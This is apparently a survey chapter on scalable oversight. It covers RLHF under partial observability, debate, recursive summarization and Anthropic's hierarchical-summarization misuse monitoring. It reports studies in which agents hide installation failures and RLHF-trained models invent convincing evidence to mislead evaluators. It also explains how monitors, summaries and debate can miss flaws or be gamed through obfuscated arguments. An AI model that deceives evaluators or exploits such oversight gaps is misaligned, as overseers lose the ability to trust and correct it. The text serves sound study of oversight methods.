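In the simplified example with *p* = 0.5, the evaluator's choices show that silence is worth 2 more than a visible failure. A learner that knows *p* can conclude only that the values of success and hidden failure average 2. The true values, 5 for success and −1 for hidden failure, fit this, but so do −1 and 5, or even −96 and 100. An agent trained with 5 and −1 swapped would aim for hidden failures, each with a true value of −1, when it could have averaged 2.5 by showing its errors.

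The ambiguity disappears if other observations supply the missing information. Suppose some successes leave a visible message, and the learner can assume the message doesn't affect their value. If the evaluator rates those runs 5, a hidden failure must be worth 2 × 2 − 5 = −1.

A return function fits the feedback if and only if it differs from the true one by a constant plus a function that meets two conditions. The function must average to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation, and it must be a sum of rewards for individual states. The second condition often narrows the possibilities, because the same state appears in many histories and a reward learned from one applies to the others. The constant is harmless because it changes every policy's score equally. If only the zero function meets both conditions, the feedback determines the best policy, and small errors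 in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns.

Lang and colleagues tested this on the CUDA example and on a similar one in which the agent installs NumPy, a library for the programming language Python. In the NumPy example, a normal installation prints only errors, so silence can mean success or no attempt, and the agent can choose to print a long log instead. They compared standard RLHF with a version that knew the evaluator's beliefs:

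| Task and success rate | What the evaluator believes about silence | Best policy | Standard RLHF | RLHF that knows the beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | install, show errors | installs, hides errors | installs, hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | stop after the drivers | installs, shows errors | stops after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | install with normal log | doesn't install | installs with normal log |
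| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | install with normal log | installs with long log | installs with normal log |

Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, and knowing the evaluator's beliefs fixed three of them. The remaining case still failed because the feedback was ambiguous. A successful CUDA installation produces the same message whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the feedback determines only the average value of these two kinds of success. A learner can therefore overvalue success with error messages switched off. The second case had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck.

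The evaluator in these experiments was a formula that gave exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories, so the results confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about how people judge.

### Real evaluators under time pressure

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary RLHF makes a language model more convincing to people without making it more accurate. The researchers used two tasks whose answers they could check. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small for the time.

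For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgements of arguments about similar questions. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The rule matched people's verdicts almost as well as different people's verdicts matched each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

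Then 35 experienced readers judged answers, with up to three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience judged programs, with up to ten minutes per program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The last column of the table counts only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

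| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces the figures, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with general preferences. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time with only two possible verdicts.

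The evaluators still took care after RLHF. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

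Before RLHF, the model often exposed its mistakes by arguing for one answer and ending up defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its faulty programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while a faulty program from before RLHF passed 58% but had a mistake that evaluators could easily find.

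In these tasks, unlike in the installation log example, the evaluators could see the whole passage or program, but they lacked time and sometimes skill. Lang and Forré's version of the theory covers this case too, because it allows people to hold false beliefs about a run they have seen in full. In the programming task, the reward itself was a crude abstraction that put every program that passed two easy tests in the same cell. The programming result is therefore less typical of RLHF than the other two, since it used no reward model trained on human feedback. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits or the evaluators' expertise, so the experiment doesn't show how much more time or expertise would help.

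Later studies found similar effects in other tasks. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language the study measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and statements that are true but misleading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests that evaluators also easily merge answers that are well sourced with answers that only look well sourced. Telling them apart requires checking the sources, and the people who compare answers for training usually skip this step because it is expensive.

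### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Developers can try to correct for the evaluator's mistakes. The version of RLHF that was given the evaluator's beliefs did this, but it needed the probability of every history given every observation. No one could write these probabilities down for a real system, and people don't think that way. Lang and Forré instead assume that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. The return of a run is then the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes or dislikes it.

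In one example, an evaluator fails to notice a security hole in a piece of code. If the evaluator never notices security holes in any of the code they see, their feedback contains no information about how bad security holes are. A return function that rewards security holes then fits the feedback as well as the true return function does.

A reward learner can sometimes correct for a security hole that the evaluator missed, even if the evaluator noticed a hole in only one other piece of code. Say that valid code is worth 4 and a security hole −10. The evaluator gives 4 to the code with the unnoticed hole and −6 to the code with the noticed one. Standard RLHF treats these as two pieces of code with the same features and different ratings, so it would settle on something like the average, −1. A learner with information about which hole the evaluator missed can work out both values and give both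 pieces −6. This works because the evaluator marks code down for the holes they notice.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity vanishes if the true features of every possible run are a weighted combination of the features that the evaluator believed they saw in the runs they rated. For this to hold, the evaluator must recognize every kind of problem that can occur at least some of the time. A hazard that no evaluator ever recognizes stays merged with safe behaviour, however well developers model the evaluator.

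Prior knowledge can sometimes make up for what the evaluator can't see. In another example, a robot hand moves on a small grid and presses a button, and the evaluator sees the scene only from below. They can't tell a scene from its mirror image, so their feedback can't rule out a return function that rewards pressing the button in one and penalizes it in the other. Developers can remove this ambiguity by assuming that mirror images are equally good.

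Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model so that developers don't have to list features by hand. One version of the model reads what the evaluator saw and imitates their understanding, either because a prompt tells it to think like a typical human evaluator or because it comes from an earlier, less capable stage of training. Developers fit a simple scoring rule to this version's internal activity to predict the evaluator's ratings. They then apply the same rule to the full model, which reads the complete run. This works only if the full model recognizes everything the evaluator cares about and the imitating version misses exactly what the evaluator misses. Lang and Forré call the imitation step the most speculative part of their proposal and ran no experiments.

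The theory also assumes that evaluators have a single, stable return function. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that people often form an opinion only when asked, and that wording and context influence the answer. When they removed the most inconsistent evaluators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Modeling what evaluators believed they saw can't correct for a lack of preferences.

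### Showing the evaluator more

It is often simpler to split the cell directly. In the installation example, a record of each command's outcome that the agent can't alter would separate success from hidden failure, and nobody would need to estimate *p*. But full records take longer to check, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few slow judgements based on full information with many quick ones.

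An evaluator who rates an AI system's advice immediately cannot see what the advice leads to. *RLHS* (2025) proposes *hindsight simulation*, in which the evaluator sees a simulated outcome of the advice before rating it. A shopper, for example, would learn whether the recommended product meets their needs. The system then has less to gain from raising false hopes. The method requires an accurate simulator, and the evaluator still cannot see any harm that the simulator leaves out.

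Another approach is to have a second AI system read what the evaluator can't. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent together with a *monitor* that reads the complete record of each run. The monitor either describes how the agent deceived the evaluator or reports that there was no deception. A third model, the verifier, checks the monitor's claim against the record. If the verifier confirms a claim of deception, the monitor receives a reward and the agent receives a penalty.

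The expected penalty must exceed what the agent gains by deceiving. In the installation example with *p* = 0.5, hiding a failure raises the agent's score from 0 to 2. If a monitor catches every hidden failure, any penalty above 2 removes the incentive to hide. If it catches only half, the penalty must be above 4.

Li and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, neither the agent nor the monitor can do better than when the agent is honest and the monitor is accurate. The penalty must be large enough, some honest policy must be among the best, and the verifier's expected scoring error must stay below half the reward for a correct accusation. This last condition applies to every possible run, so high average accuracy isn't enough. If the verifier consistently misjudges one kind of deception, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent can learn to use that kind.

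They tested the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in role-playing, question answering with a search tool, and online shopping. It reduced deception in role-playing by 26.0% more than the best alternative. Success without deception was 15.3% higher than with the best alternative in question answering and 39.8% higher in shopping. The advantage remained when a noticeably weaker monitor supervised a stronger agent. These results are encouraging for small agents, but longer tasks produce longer records, which are harder for the monitor and the verifier to check.

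More information doesn't help an evaluator who can't take it in. The evaluators in Wen's study had the complete passage and still approved most of the wrong answers after RLHF. Longer records can even encourage overjustification, because an agent that earns approval with lengthy proofs of its work has a reason to produce more of them.

### Asking the model what it knows

The agent that hid its error message had information that the evaluator lacked. If the evaluator could ask whether the installation succeeded and rely on the answer, the partial view would matter much less. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem as *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which means getting a model to report the information it has about the hidden state, even when the evaluator can't check.

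Training the model to answer such questions runs into the original difficulty. If the model is rewarded whenever the evaluator considers its answer correct, a model that reports what it knows and a model that reports what the evaluator would believe give the same answers whenever the evaluator is right. When the evaluator is wrong, the second model gets more reward, so the training data can't favour honesty in the cases where it is most needed.

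Researchers have tried to bypass the model's answers by reading its internal activity with a *probe*, a small program trained to recognize a property such as truth. Lang and Forré cite studies in which probes could sometimes tell whether a statement was true even when the model's answer was the opposite. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had scored 99.3% at recognizing faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it, on a scale where chance is 50% and perfect detection is 100%. On code from their own models after RLHF, even an improved version did little better than chance.

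*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* interprets this result as a failure to transfer from one task to another. The relevant signal could be present in a form that the probe hadn't learned to recognize, so the result doesn't show that the models lacked the knowledge. Small models may also often not have known that their programs were wrong, in which case there was no such knowledge to elicit.

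ELK therefore requires a model that represents the relevant fact, a method for extracting that fact even in cases people can't check, and a translation from the model's concepts into human ones. Lang and colleagues described ELK as unsolved in 2024. To test a method, researchers need situations that look good to an evaluator but whose true state the researchers know. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) offers tests for a closely related problem, in which an AI system makes the measurements look good without achieving the result. Even with a working method, an evaluator would have to ask about the right things, and someone who has never thought of hidden error messages may not ask about them.

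AI systems can also help evaluators with material that is too long or difficult to judge alone, by summarizing it or debating each other about it.

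## Judges who see only extracts: recursive summaries and debate

*Scalable oversight* means helping people, or weaker AI systems, supervise work they could not check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people did tasks while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did much better than the assistant did alone, or than they did without it.

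If the material is too long to read, the judge has to work from an extract, and whoever chooses the extract decides which situations the judge can tell apart. The extract can be a summary or a set of passages that two opponents pick to prove each other wrong.

### A tree of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. The books averaged over 100,000 words, but the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. People needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it.

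A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens, joined 10 to 13 of these summaries and summarized the result. It repeated this until around 120,000 tokens of text had been reduced to one summary of at most 384 tokens, usually after four rounds. At each step it also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so it had some idea of the story so far.

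People trained the model by writing sample summaries and choosing the better of two outputs. They judged each summary only against its input, which was the book's text at the lowest level and other summaries at higher levels. A rater near the top could therefore approve a summary that was faithful to its input even if that input had already left out the book's main event.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received the same scores, but on average they were rated far higher than the model's. Summaries of whole books also scored clearly lower than those from any individual step, because errors from every level added up. Raters complained most about actions attributed to the wrong character, then about summaries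 missing the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president.

### Why an omission is permanent

Suppose two novels are identical except that in one, the cook buys poison on page 40. If the model gives both versions of that passage the same summary, every later step receives the same input for both books, so no model higher up the tree can tell them apart, however capable it is. Each level can merge more cells but can't split any that a lower level has merged.

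A detail also has to survive every round of summarization. If each of four rounds had an 80% chance of keeping it, it would reach the final summary only 41% of the time.

Raters were told to mark down summaries that included minor details, which is sensible for a chapter summary. But some details only turn out to be important later. Wu and colleagues give as examples mystery novels and resentment that builds through incidents too small for any chapter summary. In such cases, every step can pass its check and the final summary can still miss what the book is about.

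False statements are easier to deal with than omissions because they give the reader a claim to trace down the tree to the original text. For example, the model reported a marriage proposal in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*. A reader who doubts this can check the passage and see that the character is asking for another's hand for a dance.

The model sometimes filled gaps from memory. When the researchers renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still used the name Voldemort for the villain in its summary. This is close to the representative reading, because the model described the familiar book instead of the altered one it was given.

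One repair was to include a question at every step to indicate which distinction the model should preserve. In a sample of 100 questions about books and films, the researchers judged that ordinary summaries correctly answered 10, and summaries written with the question included answered 29. But the model had to process the whole book again for each question, and someone had to think of the question first. Wu and colleagues also considered letting raters consult the original text so they could catch omissions, but the models of the time could not read enough at once. Newer models can read an entire novel, so few people would now need the tree of summaries, but a system that summarizes its own summaries still loses distinctions.

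### Debate over a hidden text

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to bring up what the other leaves out.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens. Two copies of a language model read the story. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate, which had three rounds with at most 150 words per argument. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

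The main comparison was with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

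The human results come from 21 judges and 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy in the team's smaller trials with other questions.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. Judges became less accurate with more persuasive consultants, much as they did after RLHF in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, but more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because the side with the correct answer gained more from the selection. This is encouraging, although choosing among ready-made arguments is a much weaker pressure than training a model to win. The models had also been trained with RLHF to be honest, and they often conceded when assigned a wrong answer to defend.

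The language-model judge was less accurate without quotations, and it did best when it saw quotations but no arguments. This suggests that free-form argument helps the wrong side more than the right one.

### Debate as refinement

The judge's cell begins as the set of all stories that fit the question and the extracts so far. The cell is mixed if the first answer is right in some of these stories and wrong in others. A debater who quotes an overlooked passage rules out every story without it, which can separate the stories where the answer is right from those where it is wrong.

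The agent from the previous section that hid its error messages might produce a log too long for the evaluator to read. Suppose one debater quotes the line "installation finished", and the other quotes an earlier command that discards all errors. The evaluator can now distinguish this run from one with visible errors, but still can't tell whether the installation worked. A third quotation, from a later program that could not find the new software, would show that it failed.

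This loosely resembles the CEGAR loop, with the opponent choosing the split and the quotation checker comparing the claim with the concrete record. But CEGAR replays an entire path through the real system, while the checker confirms only that the quoted words occur, and a character who says "I never left the ship" may be lying. CEGAR also continues until it proves or refutes the property, while a debate stops after a fixed number of rounds even if the judge's cell is still mixed.

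An opponent's failure to produce a refuting passage is evidence that none exists. Suppose half of all stories contain a passage that refutes a given answer, and the opponent finds 90% of these passages. If the opponent produces nothing, the probability that one exists drops from 50% to 9%. If the opponent finds only half of them, it drops to 33%. With a lone consultant who conceals them, it stays at 50%, because the consultant would have produced nothing either way.

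That matches what went wrong in consultancy. In 74% of the human judges' mistakes there, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted real passages but avoided the ones that would have refuted that answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use an AI system are usually in the same position as these judges, since they review one model's answer with nobody to contradict it.

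### When the judge can already see everything

If debate works mainly by revealing hidden evidence, it should help less when nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with and without hidden evidence on nine sets of questions, using language models as judges, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

When only the debaters could read the source article, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than with consultancy or no help. The weakest judge did no better with a debate than with no help. All the judges did best when they read the article themselves, so an overseer who can read the full record should not replace it with a debate about it.

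Debate still beat consultancy on questions in mathematics, logic and science, where the judge and debaters had the same information. But consultancy is an easy baseline, because half the consultants have to argue for a wrong answer. One mid-strength judge did slightly better with debate than when answering alone, and another showed no significant advantage. The weakest judge and a judge as strong as the debaters both did worse with debate than alone.

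Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose its answer. Judges then tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. When it had an opponent, judges caught far more of its wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more of its right ones.

Experiments with newer models have given clearer results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) showed judges programming and logic problems in full, along with a stronger model's solution. A critic, another copy of the stronger model, could agree or disagree with the solution. The third column shows how much debate improved the judge's score over consultancy, on a 100-point measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself, in a sample of its correct verdicts.

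| Stronger model | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

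In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what it had read. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues present this pattern as a hypothesis. They also found that nearly all of the effect came from the critic's first statement, since leaving out the later rounds changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairs.

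The judges in those pairs scored within 3 points of their critics, so a flaw that the critic misses will probably get past the judge too. This problem may get worse as systems become stronger. According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four oversight games and found that debate did best for a given difference in skill, but that success rates in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

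### Passages nobody quotes and quotations the judge misreads

Human judges still chose the wrong answer in 12% of the debates run by Khan and colleagues, who read all of these transcripts to find out why. In two thirds of them, the debater with the correct answer chose its quotations badly. Often the story contained a decisive passage that neither debater quoted. In about a quarter, the judge misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in it. In another quarter, which overlaps with the other groups, the right answer was hard to prove with quotations at all. Language-model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions.

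Better debaters and more careful judges would reduce these errors but would not help with a danger outside the question, a limit debate shares with model checking. For example, if the question is whether the software works, and the log also shows that the agent copied the user's passwords, neither debater gains anything by pointing this out.

Letting the judge ask questions might seem an obvious remedy, but it made no difference to the accuracy of human judges in debates.

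### Flaws that nobody can find

Some arguments are too long for any judge to read. In *recursive debate*, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed claim until they reach something a person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The dispute narrows to one function, then to a library that the function calls, and finally to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

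This works only if the opponent can locate the flaw. Barnes (2020) described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can tell which one is wrong. The problem had arisen unplanned in experiments.

The standard example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test tells both debaters that the number is not prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find the two factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these assertions is false but not which. Whichever range the opponent picks, the debater divides it into ten again. If one part in ten is false at each level, an opponent who guesses reaches the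 flaw after six rounds once in a million debates. (In this example the judge could run the quick test too. The worry is about arguments that a debater has good reason to distrust but no such test to point to.)

Verified quotations don't help, because almost every extract the opponent can point to is correct. The judge's cell contains both sound arguments and arguments with one hidden flaw, and nobody can produce the evidence needed to separate the two, even though it is clear that this is the distinction that matters.

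An earlier proposal by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem by requiring debaters to write out the complete argument in a form people could judge. For a large program, debaters would have to explain how and why every piece works.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change what the opponent has to do. The *estimator* no longer needs to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

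1. The *prover* gives an answer, and the estimator states a probability for it.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives probabilities for them, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person can judge it directly.

The prover earns a reward at the start for giving an answer that the estimator rates as likely. After that, it earns more only by finding an error in an estimate and correctly identifying whether the estimate is too high or too low. In the last round, an error is a gap between the estimate and the human verdict. In earlier rounds, it is any inconsistency between the estimate for a claim and the estimates for its parts.

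With the ten ranges, the estimator can give each assertion a 90% chance of being true and also hold that exactly one is false, which fits its estimate that the number is not prime. Suppose the judge has time to check only one range. If the prover says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the assertion is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying that 90% is too high also averages 0. A prover that can't locate the flaw therefore gains nothing on average from these challenges, and it has given up the initial reward by claiming that the number is prime.

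An honest prover needs more favourable conditions. It must know the correct answer to every subclaim, and its argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with a probability of at most ε changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. A proof with ten essential steps is more fragile. If exactly one step is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each step has only a 10% chance of being wrong but the proof always fails. This makes ρ 10, and every added step increases it.

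An estimator can therefore cast doubt on a correct but delicate proof just as it does on the false claim about the prime number. The protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind, so it rejects both, which is the worst-case reading of a mixed cell. This prevents dishonest provers from benefiting from obfuscation, but it also makes some honest provers lose arguments they should have won. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer can check, and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

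The theorem also covers only average rewards over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on any particular one. It assumes the human verdict in the last round is correct. It shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but the procedure in the proof needs the true answers and would take far too long, so training would have to find such an estimator some other way. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, and this factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

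The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version. The paper reports no experiments, so it is still unknown whether language models can learn to play the estimator's part.

Any form of debate also needs a specific question, which a company searching millions of conversations for misuse often doesn't have.

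## Summaries that help reviewers find misuse of an AI service

In October 2024, the AI company Anthropic gave its Claude models the ability to operate a computer by clicking and typing. Anthropic expected some kinds of misuse, such as spam and fraud, but thought others might appear only once people used the feature, so it had no complete list of harms to search for. Its staff also couldn't read every record. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the method the company adopted. A language model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, so that a reviewer can see what an account has been doing overall.

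### What a score for each interaction leaves out

Companies usually look for misuse with *classifiers*, models trained to recognize particular harms. A classifier reduces each interaction to a number. To find harmful users, the company combines these numbers into a measure such as the *violation rate*, the share of a user's interactions that the classifier flags as harmful.

This works badly for harms made up of many acts that each look harmless. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be a developer testing the page or the operator of a *click farm*, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Suppose every click scores 0.02 and the threshold for a violation is 0.5. After 500 clicks, both users have an average score of 0.02 and a violation rate of zero. They are in the same cell, and more clicks would not separate them.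 Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would flag the developer too.

The scores omit details that could distinguish the two, such as which sites the user visited, what they clicked on and what purpose they gave. A classifier also detects only the kinds of harm in its training data. If a new kind of misuse gets a low score, nobody reviews it, because having people read unflagged conversations would raise privacy concerns and take too long.

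### From single interactions to a report on an account

Hierarchical summarization keeps some of those details. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads one complete interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It writes a summary of a few hundred tokens that covers the user's intent, any effects in the real world, and details such as the languages used.
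2. The model then reads hundreds of these interaction summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a *usage summary*. This lists the different types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The model also assigns the usage to a harm tier. Its instructions define the tiers and give examples for each, but they also tell it to flag overtly harmful use that the definitions don't cover.
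4. Reviewers use the tiers to decide which usage summaries to read. If a reviewer agrees that a summary points to a violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. If these confirm the violation, the company can warn or ban the user.

The second step lets the model compare interactions, which a classifier can't do if it reads them one at a time. But, as with the recursive summaries of books, the second step can't restore a distinction that the first step dropped. If 500 interaction summaries contain only "clicked a button on a website", the usage summary can show that there was a lot of clicking but not whether it was fraud.

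The citations let a reviewer who doubts a summary return to the original records for more detail. Since the model chooses which interactions to cite, the random sample provides a separate check. The sample works best for harms that recur. If nine in ten of an account's interactions are fake clicks, 20 random ones will almost certainly include some. If only one in a hundred is harmful, a sample that size will include a harmful one 18% of the time.

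How much a summary merges depends on the instructions given to the summarizer. Sumers and colleagues withhold theirs to make attacks on the summarizer harder, but *Hodoscope* (2026), which concerns misbehaviour by AI agents, includes its full prompt. Under this prompt, the summary of each action should have about ten words on what the agent did and about ten on why. Agents that do the same thing in different codebases should get nearly identical summaries, which makes similar actions easier to spot. The summary must distinguish failed attempts from completed ones, but must not summarize the content of successful output. It may therefore fail to show whether a file that the agent read contained ordinary code or someone's password, unless the agent's apparent motive makes this clear.

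Anthropic's system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, a harm its instructions hadn't specifically covered. Reviewers therefore don't have to name every hazard in advance, as an engineer must when writing a property for a model checker or a label for a reinforcement learner. But buying ingredients for explosives is obviously suspicious, so a language model can flag it without specific instructions. An unlisted harm that resembles ordinary business would be a harder test. The worst misuse that Sumers and colleagues report, apart from the activity of known *red-teamers* (people who attack a system to test it), was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

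According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company also began using the method to look for harmful cyber activity, and found it useful for spotting large-scale misuse such as automated influence operations. Anthropic says the method helped it detect, investigate and ban several accounts, including one that ran influence networks for multiple clients. It used the method together with classifiers and Clio, a tool that groups conversations from many users by topic. These cases show that the combination finds real misuse, but they don't show how much it misses.

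### What the 96% and 98% measure

Anthropic's staff checked the interaction summaries against the original records. They asked whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and complete (capturing everything important), and answered "yes", "mostly", "partially" or "no". "Mostly" allowed for minor faults, while "partially" meant major ones. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful.

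These are good results for a model from 2024, and they suggest that the summaries of most interactions are reliable, but they are much weaker evidence about the summaries of harmful ones. Suppose the raters checked 1,000 interactions, of which 10 were harmful. A score of 98% means 20 summaries were not complete enough, and these could include all 10 harmful interactions or none of them. The sample combined real use with red-teaming, so it probably contained more harmful cases than ordinary traffic does. But Sumers and colleagues don't report the sample's size or its share of harmful cases, so readers can't work out a miss rate.

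A separate test on harmful interactions would answer the question if it were large enough. If summaries hide the harm in 1% of harmful interactions, the probability of testing 300 of them without a miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if 300 harmful cases produce no miss, the testers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. More generally, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n* after *n* cases without a miss, which is known as the *rule of three*. With 30 cases the limit is about 10%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. If the testers find one miss among 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

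The rule applies only if the cases are independent and represent the harm in question. Testing on three hundred variations of a click farm would provide little evidence of how well summaries reveal attempts to buy explosives. A company that wants a 1% limit for each of ten kinds of harm needs about 3,000 cases.

A missed detail also matters more for some harms than for others. If summaries of a click farm's 500 interactions each had an independent 2% chance of leaving out the important detail, about 490 would still show it. The click farm would escape notice only if most of its summaries had the same omission, which could happen if the summarizer routinely dropped that detail as unimportant. A single attempt to buy explosives has only one summary, so one omission could hide it.

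Sumers and colleagues found the usage summaries harder to validate because they contain broader inferences. They measured the harm tiers against the reviewers' verdicts, using *precision* (the share of flagged accounts that are harmful) and *recall* (the share of harmful accounts that the system flags). But the reviewers opened the original records only if the usage summary suggested a violation. Suppose 100 accounts are harmful and the summaries reveal the harm in 70 of them. The reviewers don't open the records of the other 30, so they count those accounts as harmless. If the system flags those 70 but not the other 30, its measured recall is 100%, although its true recall is 70%.

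To find such misses, reviewers would have to read random records from accounts whose summaries look harmless. This is slow when misuse is rare. If one interaction in 10,000 is harmful, they would have to read about three million interactions to find 300 harmful ones. Testers therefore usually construct harmful cases themselves.

### Monitors tested on constructed cases

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents CUAHarm, a set of tests that includes 52 harmful tasks for AI agents that operate a computer, such as disabling a firewall or tampering with a company's revenue figures. The agents worked on isolated computers, and a program checked whether they had succeeded. The study tested nine language models as agents and four as monitors, which judged whether each task was malicious. For comparison, the monitors also judged the agents' responses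 to 52 ordinary harmful requests, such as writing fake news.

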